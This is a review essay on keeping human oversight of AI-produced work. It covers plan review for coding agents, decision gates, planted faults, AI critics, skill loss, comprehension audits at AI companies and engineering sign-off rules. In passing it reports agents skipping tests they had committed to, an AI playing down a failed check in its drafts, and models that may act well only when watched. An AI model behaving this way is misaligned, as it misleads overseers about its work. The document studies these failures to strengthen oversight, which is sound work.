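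An engineer who calculated 7 mm for a wall, as in the earlier example of anchoring, shouldn't simply move towards the AI's 4 mm. Averaging two estimates can be sensible, because it halves the variance of the error if they are equally accurate and their errors are independent. But here one of the calculations has probably left out a load, and the engineer should find out which. Writing down the 7 mm before seeing the AI's figure at least records the disagreement, so a colleague can ask about it. This needn't take long, because the engineer only has to estimate the few dimensions that matter most.

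### Reviewing the plan before work starts

Many coding agents can write a plan for the developer to approve before they change any code, but developers often skim it. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One described a plan that depended on an impossible network connection. The reasons it was impossible were recorded deep in another team's documentation. The plan looked complete, and nothing in it showed that the agent hadn't read those documents.

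Felder and colleagues then built a tool, Waypoint, that makes such gaps easier to see. The agent has to list its assumptions and cite the evidence for each, state what it could not inspect, and explain its main choices and the alternatives it rejected. It also writes pass-or-fail acceptance criteria and marks those that only a person can judge. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a criterion. The agent starts building only when the developer accepts the plan.

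Sixteen developers each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They made 83 separate comments and requests with Waypoint, compared with 54 in plan mode. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. They also made fewer requests about how the plan was presented.

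Agents then built all 32 plans without help. Felder and colleagues traced the commitments that developers had added and found that agents kept 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Most of the broken commitments in the ordinary plans were tests or final checks that the agent never ran. This result is useful to the developers described earlier who review the plan and assume the agent will follow it.

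It is still unclear whether Waypoint helps people catch flawed plans, because the experiment did not plant any flaws. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, and so did 16 that agents built with no plan at all. (The tests were not thorough. One implementation from an ordinary plan passed them although the agent had left out the web and mobile parts.)

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), and 15 of the 16 thought it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly. Waypoint might have made people more confident without making them better informed, though such a short quiz with 16 people could easily miss a real improvement. An oral examination would be a better test.

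Because of the extra care, review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 without it. Building also took longer, at 21.7 minutes instead of 15.0, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29.

A larger experiment suggests that asking people to think about assumptions may not be enough. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate fault. After seeing the plan and draft, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one of the steps, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

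People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest faults, and those who answered the "what if" question missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so neither question was clearly better than no question. In an analysis that adjusted for the task and participants' traits, people asked about assumptions were less accurate than those asked nothing. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

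Many experienced developers put their effort into planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 of them work with coding agents on their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. The researchers also studied Reddit discussions in which developers described concentrating on the plan, handing some supervision to other agents, and saving instructions they kept having to repeat. This shows that careful planning is a common way to cope, but not that it catches more faults.

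Plan review should be more useful for physical work than for software, because physical work is harder to undo. But a plan's assumptions may also be harder to check. A coding agent can point to the line of code that supports an assumption, but an AI that designs a bracket usually can't inspect the wall where the bracket will hang, so a person has to inspect it.

### Decision gates

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out 280 social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the main experiment, 100 runs proceeded without stopping, and another 100 stopped three times for a person to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. The person made the first two decisions before they could see the final results. Critical failures, such as invented references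 or conclusions that the data did not support, occurred in 72% of the runs without these stops and 16% of the runs with them.

Besides having gates, the gated runs used fixed, repeatable code for data processing and statistics, while in the other runs an AI wrote that code each time. Only the gated runs included AI approval agents. The paper calls the person at the gates the "PI" (principal investigator) but does not say who this was or whether it was always the same person. Zhu and colleagues also did not record how long anyone spent on a decision.

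A follow-up experiment with 80 more runs varied the gates and the code separately. The table shows how many runs failed.

| | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Gates reduced failures from 21 of 40 runs to 13 when the rows are combined, and fixed code reduced them from 23 of 40 to 11 when the columns are combined. A simple chi-squared test gives *p* ≈ 0.07 for the gates and *p* ≈ 0.007 for the code, so the evidence that fixed code helped is considerably stronger. The gates' smaller effect can't be credited to the person alone, because the approval agents also worked at the gates.

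The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures also makes the gates look more effective than they are. They counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, so a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero.

The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in refusal, but the person at the gates probably stopped at least 19. Independent experts judged that 35 of the 100 gated runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. If so, at most 81 studies went forward, and about 20% or more of them failed. At most 65 of the gated runs can have produced a sound study, compared with 28 of the ungated ones. That is still a large improvement, though smaller than the headline result suggests.

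In one study, the fixed code made a problem hard to miss, but a person still had to act on it. The study tested whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. The fixed code produced a standard check, which showed that the two groups' trends already differed before the scheme began. The AI played this down in its early drafts, and the person refused to publish.

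Each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar in AI fees, but the human time is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether gates are good value. Refusing a dangerous footbridge is a success but leaves the town without a bridge, so a design team would also care how many usable designs the process produces.

Zhu and colleagues found the largest improvement with the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. This is weak evidence, because they did only 25 runs of each kind. If it holds for design, gates would be most useful for unusual proposals. Reviewers would need to take care with these proposals, because they also tend to reject good designs that look strange.

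### Leaving rules to software

Some teams save human attention by making software enforce every rule it can. The interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* calls this "layered supervision". Written specifications and instructions guide the AI before it starts. Automated checks then block any change that breaks a rule, leaving people to judge the overall structure, the context and how easy the software will be to maintain.

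One engineer in the study said that "if a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting," an automated scan for code that breaks set rules. A reviewer who keeps making the same comment should therefore turn it into an automated check. Another participant's team had AI agents monitor other agents for departures from the plan, so that a person could interrupt early.

Someone still has to write the rules and specifications. The same participant estimated that refining the specification now took two-thirds of the time. But neglecting the human work can take even more time. One manager described a project where AI-written changes built up for months without enough review, until the team had to throw away a major feature and start again.

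These are reports from five practitioners, one of whom later became a co-author of the study. Nobody measured whether layered supervision reduced faults. The participant whose team used AI agents to watch for drift doubted that the team's methods would work on older, less consistent software. The closest experimental support is the benefit of fixed code in Zhu and colleagues' study, but that code did work the AI would otherwise have done, rather than checking the AI's work.

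Engineers can apply the same idea to physical designs. A program can reject a drawing with a hole too close to an edge, or a bolt that isn't on the approved list, before anyone reads it. But a rule can also enforce a mistaken habit. A laboratory that had turned "don't spin these cells in a centrifuge" into an automatic check would have blocked GPT-5's best idea. When a design breaks a rule based on custom, the program should probably send it to a person instead of rejecting it.

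### Planting known faults

Airports use threat image projection to check whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the weapon was not real. This gives screeners practice with objects they almost never see and gives supervisors a record of how many each screener catches.

Laboratory research gives a reason to think that planting weapons could also keep people alert, because it makes targets less rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. However, later work suggested that people who see more targets mainly become more willing to say they have found one, so planting may also lead to more false alarms.

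Deliberately planting wrong AI suggestions can show how much they mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An employer could not have learned this from ordinary records, which would not show which suggestions were wrong. The experiment did not test whether regularly planting wrong suggestions reduces these mistakes.

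Planted faults can also help a team estimate how many real ones it is missing. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the planted faults and find *F* real ones, the total number of real faults is roughly

*F* / *c*.

Suppose a team plants 20 faults in a batch of drawings, and reviewers catch 12 of them (60%) along with 30 real faults. The batch then probably contained about 50 real faults, of which 20 remain. With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is very rough. The true catch rate could easily be from 39% to 78%, which would leave between about 8 and 47 real faults undiscovered.

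The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. They may be easier, especially if a person invents obvious ones while the AI's real mistakes look plausible. Faults that reviewers have missed in past projects would make a better test.

Design teams that plant faults to test reviewers have to be more careful than airports that test screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. The fake weapon is only in the image, but a wrong dimension in a shared drawing stays there until someone corrects it. The team should therefore plant faults only in copies, keep a list of them, and check that list before anything gets built. Planted faults also take up reviewers' time, and people may resent them if managers use the results to punish.

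### Showing reviewers an AI critique

Drexler's scheme relied on AI critics to help people choose. In 2024, OpenAI tested this kind of help with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in code. OpenAI reported that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT outperformed people without it about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People working with CriticGPT also flagged fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone.

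More recent trials suggest that reviewers' accuracy depends heavily on what the AI shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking facts, on cases where the AI was relatively unsure of its answer. Some kinds helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. The best approach showed only the evidence the AI had found and search results, without the AI's verdict. When the AI was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, the evidence did no harm, with accuracy at 64.0% compared with 61.5% without help.

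Written arguments are riskier. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and the effect may depend on whether people can check the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations gave the best accuracy on logic problems from a law school admission test and best helped people recover from the AI's errors. On visual puzzles, the explanations were no better than the answer alone. It is easier to follow a logical argument line by line than to check a description in words against a pattern of shapes.

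Giving reviewers more criticism doesn't necessarily improve their checking. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show. People made more accurate decisions with its selections than with the same number of parts chosen in other ways.

These results support using short critiques that give the reviewer something to check, such as the page of a standard that a design violates. But every false alarm takes time to investigate. Apart from OpenAI's work on code, these trials were about answering questions and checking facts, so their results may not fully apply to a drawing with hundreds of dimensions.

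### A bracket carried through review

Suppose an engineer asks an AI to design the brackets for a 40 kg air-conditioning unit on an outside wall. The example and its numbers are invented.

Before opening the proposal, the engineer makes a rough calculation. The unit weighs about 400 newtons, and its centre of mass will be 0.3 m from the wall. The top anchors will be 0.4 m above the lower edge of the brackets, so the unit will pull on them with a force of about

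400 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 300 newtons,

or 150 for each of the two anchors. The engineer wants a fourfold safety margin and writes down that each anchor must hold at least 600 newtons.

Software checks the proposal first and sends it back because one bolt isn't on the approved list. The AI replaces the bolt, and the engineer starts reading. The anchors can hold 2,000 newtons each, which looks more than adequate. But the proposal lists solid concrete as an assumption about the wall, without evidence. The engineer drills a small hole and finds hollow brick, where the same anchors might hold only 200 newtons. An engineer who only compared 2,000 newtons with 600 would have approved the design.

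Next, an AI critic that has not seen the engineer's notes cites a page from the supplier's data sheet, which lists the proposed steel as quick to rust near the sea. The building is beside a harbour. The engineer had been thinking about strength and had forgotten about corrosion.

The engineer rejects the design at the review gate, before anyone buys parts, and records both reasons. The AI then proposes stainless steel and anchors made for hollow brick. The engineer approves the new version on the condition that the builder first installs one anchor and tests it with a pull of 600 newtons. The anchor holds, and the builder puts up the unit.

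The table shows what supports each step. The last row is something the team would do across many designs, not for this one alone.

| Step | Kind of support | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the load before reading | Experiments | Cognitive forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but judging first had no clear advantage over other kinds |
| Let software enforce fixed rules | Practitioners' reports | No measured effect on faults |
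| Check the listed assumptions | Experiment and practitioners' reports | Reviewers asked for more tests and evidence, but nobody measured whether they caught more flaws |
| Read the critic's evidence | Experiments | Evidence without a verdict helped fact-checkers, but the trial did not involve designs |
| Decide at a gate before buying parts | Experiment | Failures fell, but the person's share of the effect is unknown |
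| Pull on an installed anchor | Ordinary engineering practice | Directly tests the main risk, though not slow corrosion |
| Plant faults in copies of other designs | Experiments | Good for measuring what reviewers miss, less certain for keeping them alert |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and a team with 200 proposals a month couldn't follow it for all of them. For a shelf bracket, the software check and a quick load test would probably be enough. For a unit hanging over a pavement, it is worth spending a few minutes drilling a hole in the wall, because more reading would not have shown that the wall was hollow.

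## Do people still understand what they approve, and can that be tested?

The engineer in the bracket example could estimate the load quickly because they had learned to do it without help. Bainbridge worried that people who only supervise would never learn such skills. A recent experiment suggests that using AI can stop people from learning what they need to check its work, though this depends heavily on how they use it. Researchers have also proposed testing understanding by questioning the people responsible for AI-produced work.

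### What developers learned with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a software library that helps a program do several things at once and was new to all of them. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find bugs, read code and understand the ideas behind the library, because people need these abilities to oversee AI-written code.

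The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

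Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
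| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who worked without AI. So using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But the groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions.

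The experiment shows what people failed to learn in about an hour. It did not test whether experienced engineers lose what they already know. It also used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less involvement from the user, to reduce learning more.

Other evidence is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find people perform better with AI, but their ability without it afterwards is unchanged or lower, though results vary with how they interact with the AI. It doesn't conclude that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, who described learning new skills with AI and taking on work that had been beyond them. That is a benefit, but people doing work that was recently beyond them may be the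 least able to check it.

### What staff at AI companies report

Some people who build AI systems say they are losing track of their own work, and Bodkin and colleagues collected several of their statements. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He said they increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

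Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. By roon's account, people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An employee quoted in an Anthropic report described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

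These statements are believable, partly because they are unflattering to the people who made them. But we can't tell from three people how common the problem is, and Bodkin and colleagues chose quotations that support their proposal. Selsam was also writing to warn the public about AI.

A researcher who hasn't read the code might still understand the work, knowing exactly what an experiment tests and what would count against its result. Selsam's remark about perceiving the world is more worrying. If researchers learn what happened in an experiment only from a model's summary, they have no independent way to notice that the summary is wrong.

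### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a minimum level of understanding below which human oversight is empty. Someone below this "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" can still approve or refuse, but can't do it for good reasons. To stay above it, a person needs three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

- They can look for errors in an output instead of judging whether it sounds right. The bracket engineer did this by comparing the anchors' strength with an independent estimate of the load.
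- They can reconstruct the important reasoning when something goes wrong. If an anchor came loose, the engineer could work back through the load, the anchor and the wall to find the cause.
- They can recognise when to stop or call in someone else, for instance because nobody knows what the wall is made of.

Lin and colleagues want organisations to test these abilities regularly, without AI help. Software developers might diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past failure, and doctors might review a patient's chart with deliberate errors in it. If people fail, the organisation should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role or give oversight to someone who can do it.

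In their view, more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily help, because while the AI is available and usually right, it makes up for whatever people have forgotten. The loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens, so oversight seems to fail suddenly.

This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues ran no experiment, so they haven't measured whether there is a threshold or where it lies. Understanding might fade gradually, with reviewers missing a few more faults each year. An organisation could still set a pass mark, as driving tests do, even if ability doesn't jump at that point.

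The paper is less clear about what people would have to know to pass such a test. It says they needn't fully reconstruct the AI's reasoning, but also that oversight depends on whether they can replicate it. Under the stricter standard, Google's engineers might have had to reject AlphaEvolve's counterintuitive circuit even after verifying that it calculated correctly. The looser standard fits better with the cases in which people safely used designs they couldn't explain.

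Some evidence suggests that tests without AI can identify people who have skipped the learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and checked which reached two major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practice. With AI help, both groups could submit equally good work. However, a contest tests general skill, not whether someone understands a particular piece of work they approved.

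The supervision matters because people may use AI even when told not to. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after stricter warnings, so the researchers switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turned the idea of a minimum level of understanding into a procedure for companies that develop advanced AI. A comprehension audit is an oral examination of the people responsible for a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution may include many pull requests. The procedure has six main steps:

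1. Independent auditors who work inside the company follow its research and choose contributions to audit. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or people seem to have reviewed it lightly.
2. The auditors study the code, experiments and records of decisions without telling the team.
3. They notify the team and hold a meeting soon afterwards, so that people have little time to learn what they should already have known.
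4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. No one has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal, but any restrictions stay in place meanwhile.
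6. After a failure, the team pauses the work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until the team has closed the gap in its knowledge. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything and force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

The audit requires three depths of understanding.

| Required depth | What it covers | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions | What happens to a test run that stops early? |
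| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | Which results looked odd, and what did you do about them? |
| Limited | The inner workings of trained models and the root causes of their behaviour | Why does the model give this answer? (The team may say that nobody in the field knows.) |

Bodkin and colleagues include two fictional audits, which they drafted with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In one, a team has built software that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model, scores the results and automatically sends the best version to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it, people reviewed every pull request, and the team lead explains the design well. Then an auditor asks about runs that stop early. The lead says the software excludes them, but a colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median score of the completed runs. A crashed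 run could therefore be chosen as the best, nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

In the other audit, an engineer got a strange result on a benchmark, ran the benchmark again and reported only the second result. The engineer can list the likely causes of the strange result but doesn't know which one caused it, and admits having no good reason to exclude the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

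A pass therefore means only that people understand their work, which may still be unsound. Admitting a mistake doesn't count as failing, because people would otherwise hide their mistakes. The company would still need tests and ordinary review to catch the bad benchmark result.

The audits could probably be adapted to physical designs. An auditor could ask the engineer who approved the wall bracket what the wall is made of and how they know. An engineer who had only read the AI's proposal would answer "solid concrete" but couldn't say who had checked.

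### How many audits a company needs

Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on sampling. Suppose a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. If auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

*d* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*),

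rounded up to a whole number. For a 99% chance of detection when a quarter of contributions would fail,

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) ≈ 16.01,

so the company needs 17 audits. (Sixteen would fall just short, at 98.998%.) Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for a quarter of a year. The table gives their figures for other cases, plus a row for a 1% failure rate from the same formula.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
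|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits are enough to discover that a company has lost track of much of its own research, the main problem Bodkin and colleagues want to detect. Even if all 17 teams passed, that would not show that understanding is good, because the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail.

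The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every lack of understanding they encounter. If they recognise only half, a true rate of 25% appears to be 12.5%, and a 99% chance of detecting at least one case takes 35 audits.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find one dangerous contribution among hundreds, so the proposal lets auditors deliberately select important work based on what it could do. A town with a single footbridge doesn't need to sample, because it can question the people responsible for that bridge.

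### Measuring the oversight gap

Audits examine a few pieces of work closely. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that could show how AI research is changing across a whole company, many of them related to the oversight gap. By their definition, oversight requires both understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. A company with enough experts to oversee its work can therefore still have a large oversight gap if it doesn't give them time to oversee it.

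Their most direct measure is a review of past defects. The company would take a random sample of AI-produced code changes, analyses and training logs. For each one, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, what faults it had, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If faults became more common under the same amount of review, the work would probably need more oversight.

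This would provide much of the evidence missing from the study of the company that doubled its output, where researchers couldn't trace bugs to the changes that caused them. But the warning would come late, because faults can't be counted until someone discovers them. Chan and colleagues also expect it to take more effort than their other suggestions for tracking oversight, and companies may be reluctant to share embarrassing results.

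Some other measures would give earlier warnings. A company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment and count how often the company's oversight catches the attempts. It could also track how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output, or list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues caution that such a list may not match practice, since people can give the required approval without much thought.

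The companies mostly publish information about how much work AI does and how well. Besides the figures described earlier, Bodkin and colleagues list Anthropic's reports on its ability to oversee and stop agents, and OpenAI's reports on the pace of experiments and how often a person has to step in. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers.

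None of these figures measures whether staff understand the work. The rate at which people step in comes closest, but it can include both researchers who spot a flaw in the code and those who just see an error message and tell the agent to try again. Neither company has said what level of any measure would lead it to limit automation.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that companies also analyse conversations between researchers and agents, to see how often people ask probing questions and how long they spend inspecting results. These measures could help auditors decide where to look, but they couldn't replace the audits, because someone can spend an hour inspecting a result and still misunderstand it.

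### Objections to the audits

People might cram for the audit, though the short notice is meant to prevent this. Auditors can also ask follow-up questions and look for records showing what the team knew when it approved the work, and team members have to say when an answer relies on something they learned later. If an engineer learns a whole system in three days, the company gains someone who understands it, but the auditors might then mistakenly assume that teams they didn't audit understand their work equally well.

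Auditors might also be too lenient with the company. Internal auditors may face pressure not to delay a release, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to have no say in who audits them and a review board to supervise the auditors. This would help, but they acknowledge that there are few leading AI companies and few organisations with the expertise to examine them. Most of that work currently depends on the companies' cooperation, so an auditor who fails a company risks losing access to it.

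The meetings themselves would take relatively little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit, not counting the time to set up access and train the auditors. The larger burdens would be pausing releases after failures, which the trial would not do, and the time researchers spend keeping up with what their agents produce.

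Those larger burdens make competition a serious problem. Boris Cherny wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was on step 3 of his stages of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4", where hundreds or thousands of agents run and people monitor them by exception. A team working that way would find it very hard to show that it deeply understands how its software behaves. In practice, the audits would limit how far a company could automate its research, and a company that accepted the limit could fall behind one that didn't.

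Bodkin and colleagues reply that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic wants governments to require this of everyone. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. A legal requirement for all leading companies would address the competitive problem much better than a voluntary scheme.

Some researchers would reject the limit and let AI systems check each other's work. Bodkin and colleagues respond that people should keep overseeing AI research until there is a strong, evidence-based case that AI review is safe enough to replace human oversight. They note that the supporters of full automation they cite, including the start-up Recursive, also accept that making it safe is an unsolved problem.

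Nobody fully understands a trained model, but audits are still feasible because the three depths of understanding require teams to explain how they trained and tested the model, not why it behaves as it does. The audits therefore leave out some of the most serious risks. Selsam is most concerned that models can increasingly detect when people are watching and will seem well behaved even if they aren't. A team could explain its training method and test results perfectly, pass the audit, and still be wrong about how the model will act in use.

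### What a trial would have to show

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026, when nobody had yet tried them. In their proposed trial, two external auditors would grade each team separately, and the trial would count as successful only if the auditors agreed at least 90% of the time. The trial would also record smaller gaps in knowledge, since outright failures might be too rare to study.

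Bodkin and colleagues point out that if the auditors found no gaps, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the examination was too easy. One way to find out would be to ask a few volunteers to defend work they had never seen, after a day or two of preparation with AI help. If the auditors passed them, the examination would be too easy, and staff could pass it by cramming.

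Even a reliable examination might not make AI research safer, because nobody has shown that teams who can explain their work let fewer faults through. The review of past defects could help test this. A company could check whether contributions from teams that did well in an audit later show fewer faults than similar contributions from teams that did badly. It would have to leave out faults that the audits uncovered, or the teams that did badly would look worse just because someone had examined their work more closely.

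## Does making a named person answerable keep control?

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, but some professions have long used a simpler way to make people take approval seriously. They name a person who must answer for the design, and they can punish that person for careless work. Whether this keeps people in control depends on what the person must do before signing and whether being answerable makes them check more carefully.

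### Sealing a design that AI drafted

US states license professional engineers, who sign and seal the plans for structures such as bridges. Engineers may seal a plan only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not count.

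NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the society's ethics board, applies this definition to "Engineer A", an environmental engineer whose drafts a mentor used to review. After the mentor retired, Engineer A used AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to draft plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

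The board found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the plans without responsible charge, though it did not object to using AI to draft them. It compared the AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. The board was mostly satisfied with how Engineer A had checked the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private data without permission and leaving out technical citations. It found no general duty to tell clients about AI use, but encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant part.

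Most of the reviews described so far would not meet this standard. An engineer who reads an AI's finished bracket design, however carefully, has not been in responsible charge of it. The engineer in the wall-bracket example comes closer because they estimated the load beforehand, sent the first version back and set a test for the second.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) sets stricter rules in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Engineers must keep records of what they gave the AI, what it produced and how they validated the result. They should not use AI on projects for which they lack established competence. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. A comprehension audit tests the same ability, but failing one would also pause the work.

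The hardest requirement to interpret is that the engineer must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". If this means arriving at the same design by hand, nobody could seal a design like NASA's bent-wire antenna. If it means confirming by separate calculation that the design meets its requirements, an engineer could seal it. The second reading is more sensible, but the guidelines also say that engineers should be able to fully understand and replicate AI results, which fits the first reading better.

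A state board can discipline licensed engineers who break its rules, for instance by restricting what they may work on or making them retake an examination. But most US states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and software developers rarely need a licence at all. NSPE (2023) wants people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in extending licensing, but it is right that most people who approve AI-written code have no engineering licence that a board could take away.

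### How an independent check failed in Florida

One engineer's seal is often not enough for unusual structures. Florida's transportation department requires a separate firm to check the design of complex bridges. The reviewers have to verify the design with different software and their own methods, rather than just check the designer's calculations, so that they are less likely to repeat the designer's mistakes.

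On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a Miami road, killing six people and injuring ten. The case predates the AI systems discussed here, but it shows that a required check can fail even when someone signs for it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

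The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on a connection at the north end of the span and the connection's strength. One of FIGG's computer models had predicted larger forces at both ends, but FIGG designed every connection using results from two other models. A second firm, Louis Berger, was supposed to find such errors. The table shows what happened to each part of the check.

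| Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| A separate firm does the review | FIGG planned to use another of its own offices until the state told it to hire an outside firm |
| The firm is qualified for complex concrete bridges | The state had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013, but its website listed the firm as qualified by mistake |
| The review is thorough | Louis Berger cut its fee from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, then analysed only the completed bridge, leaving out the connections and the stages of construction |
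| The reviewer reports when the plans are 90% complete | The state let FIGG submit its plans for the main structure without the report |
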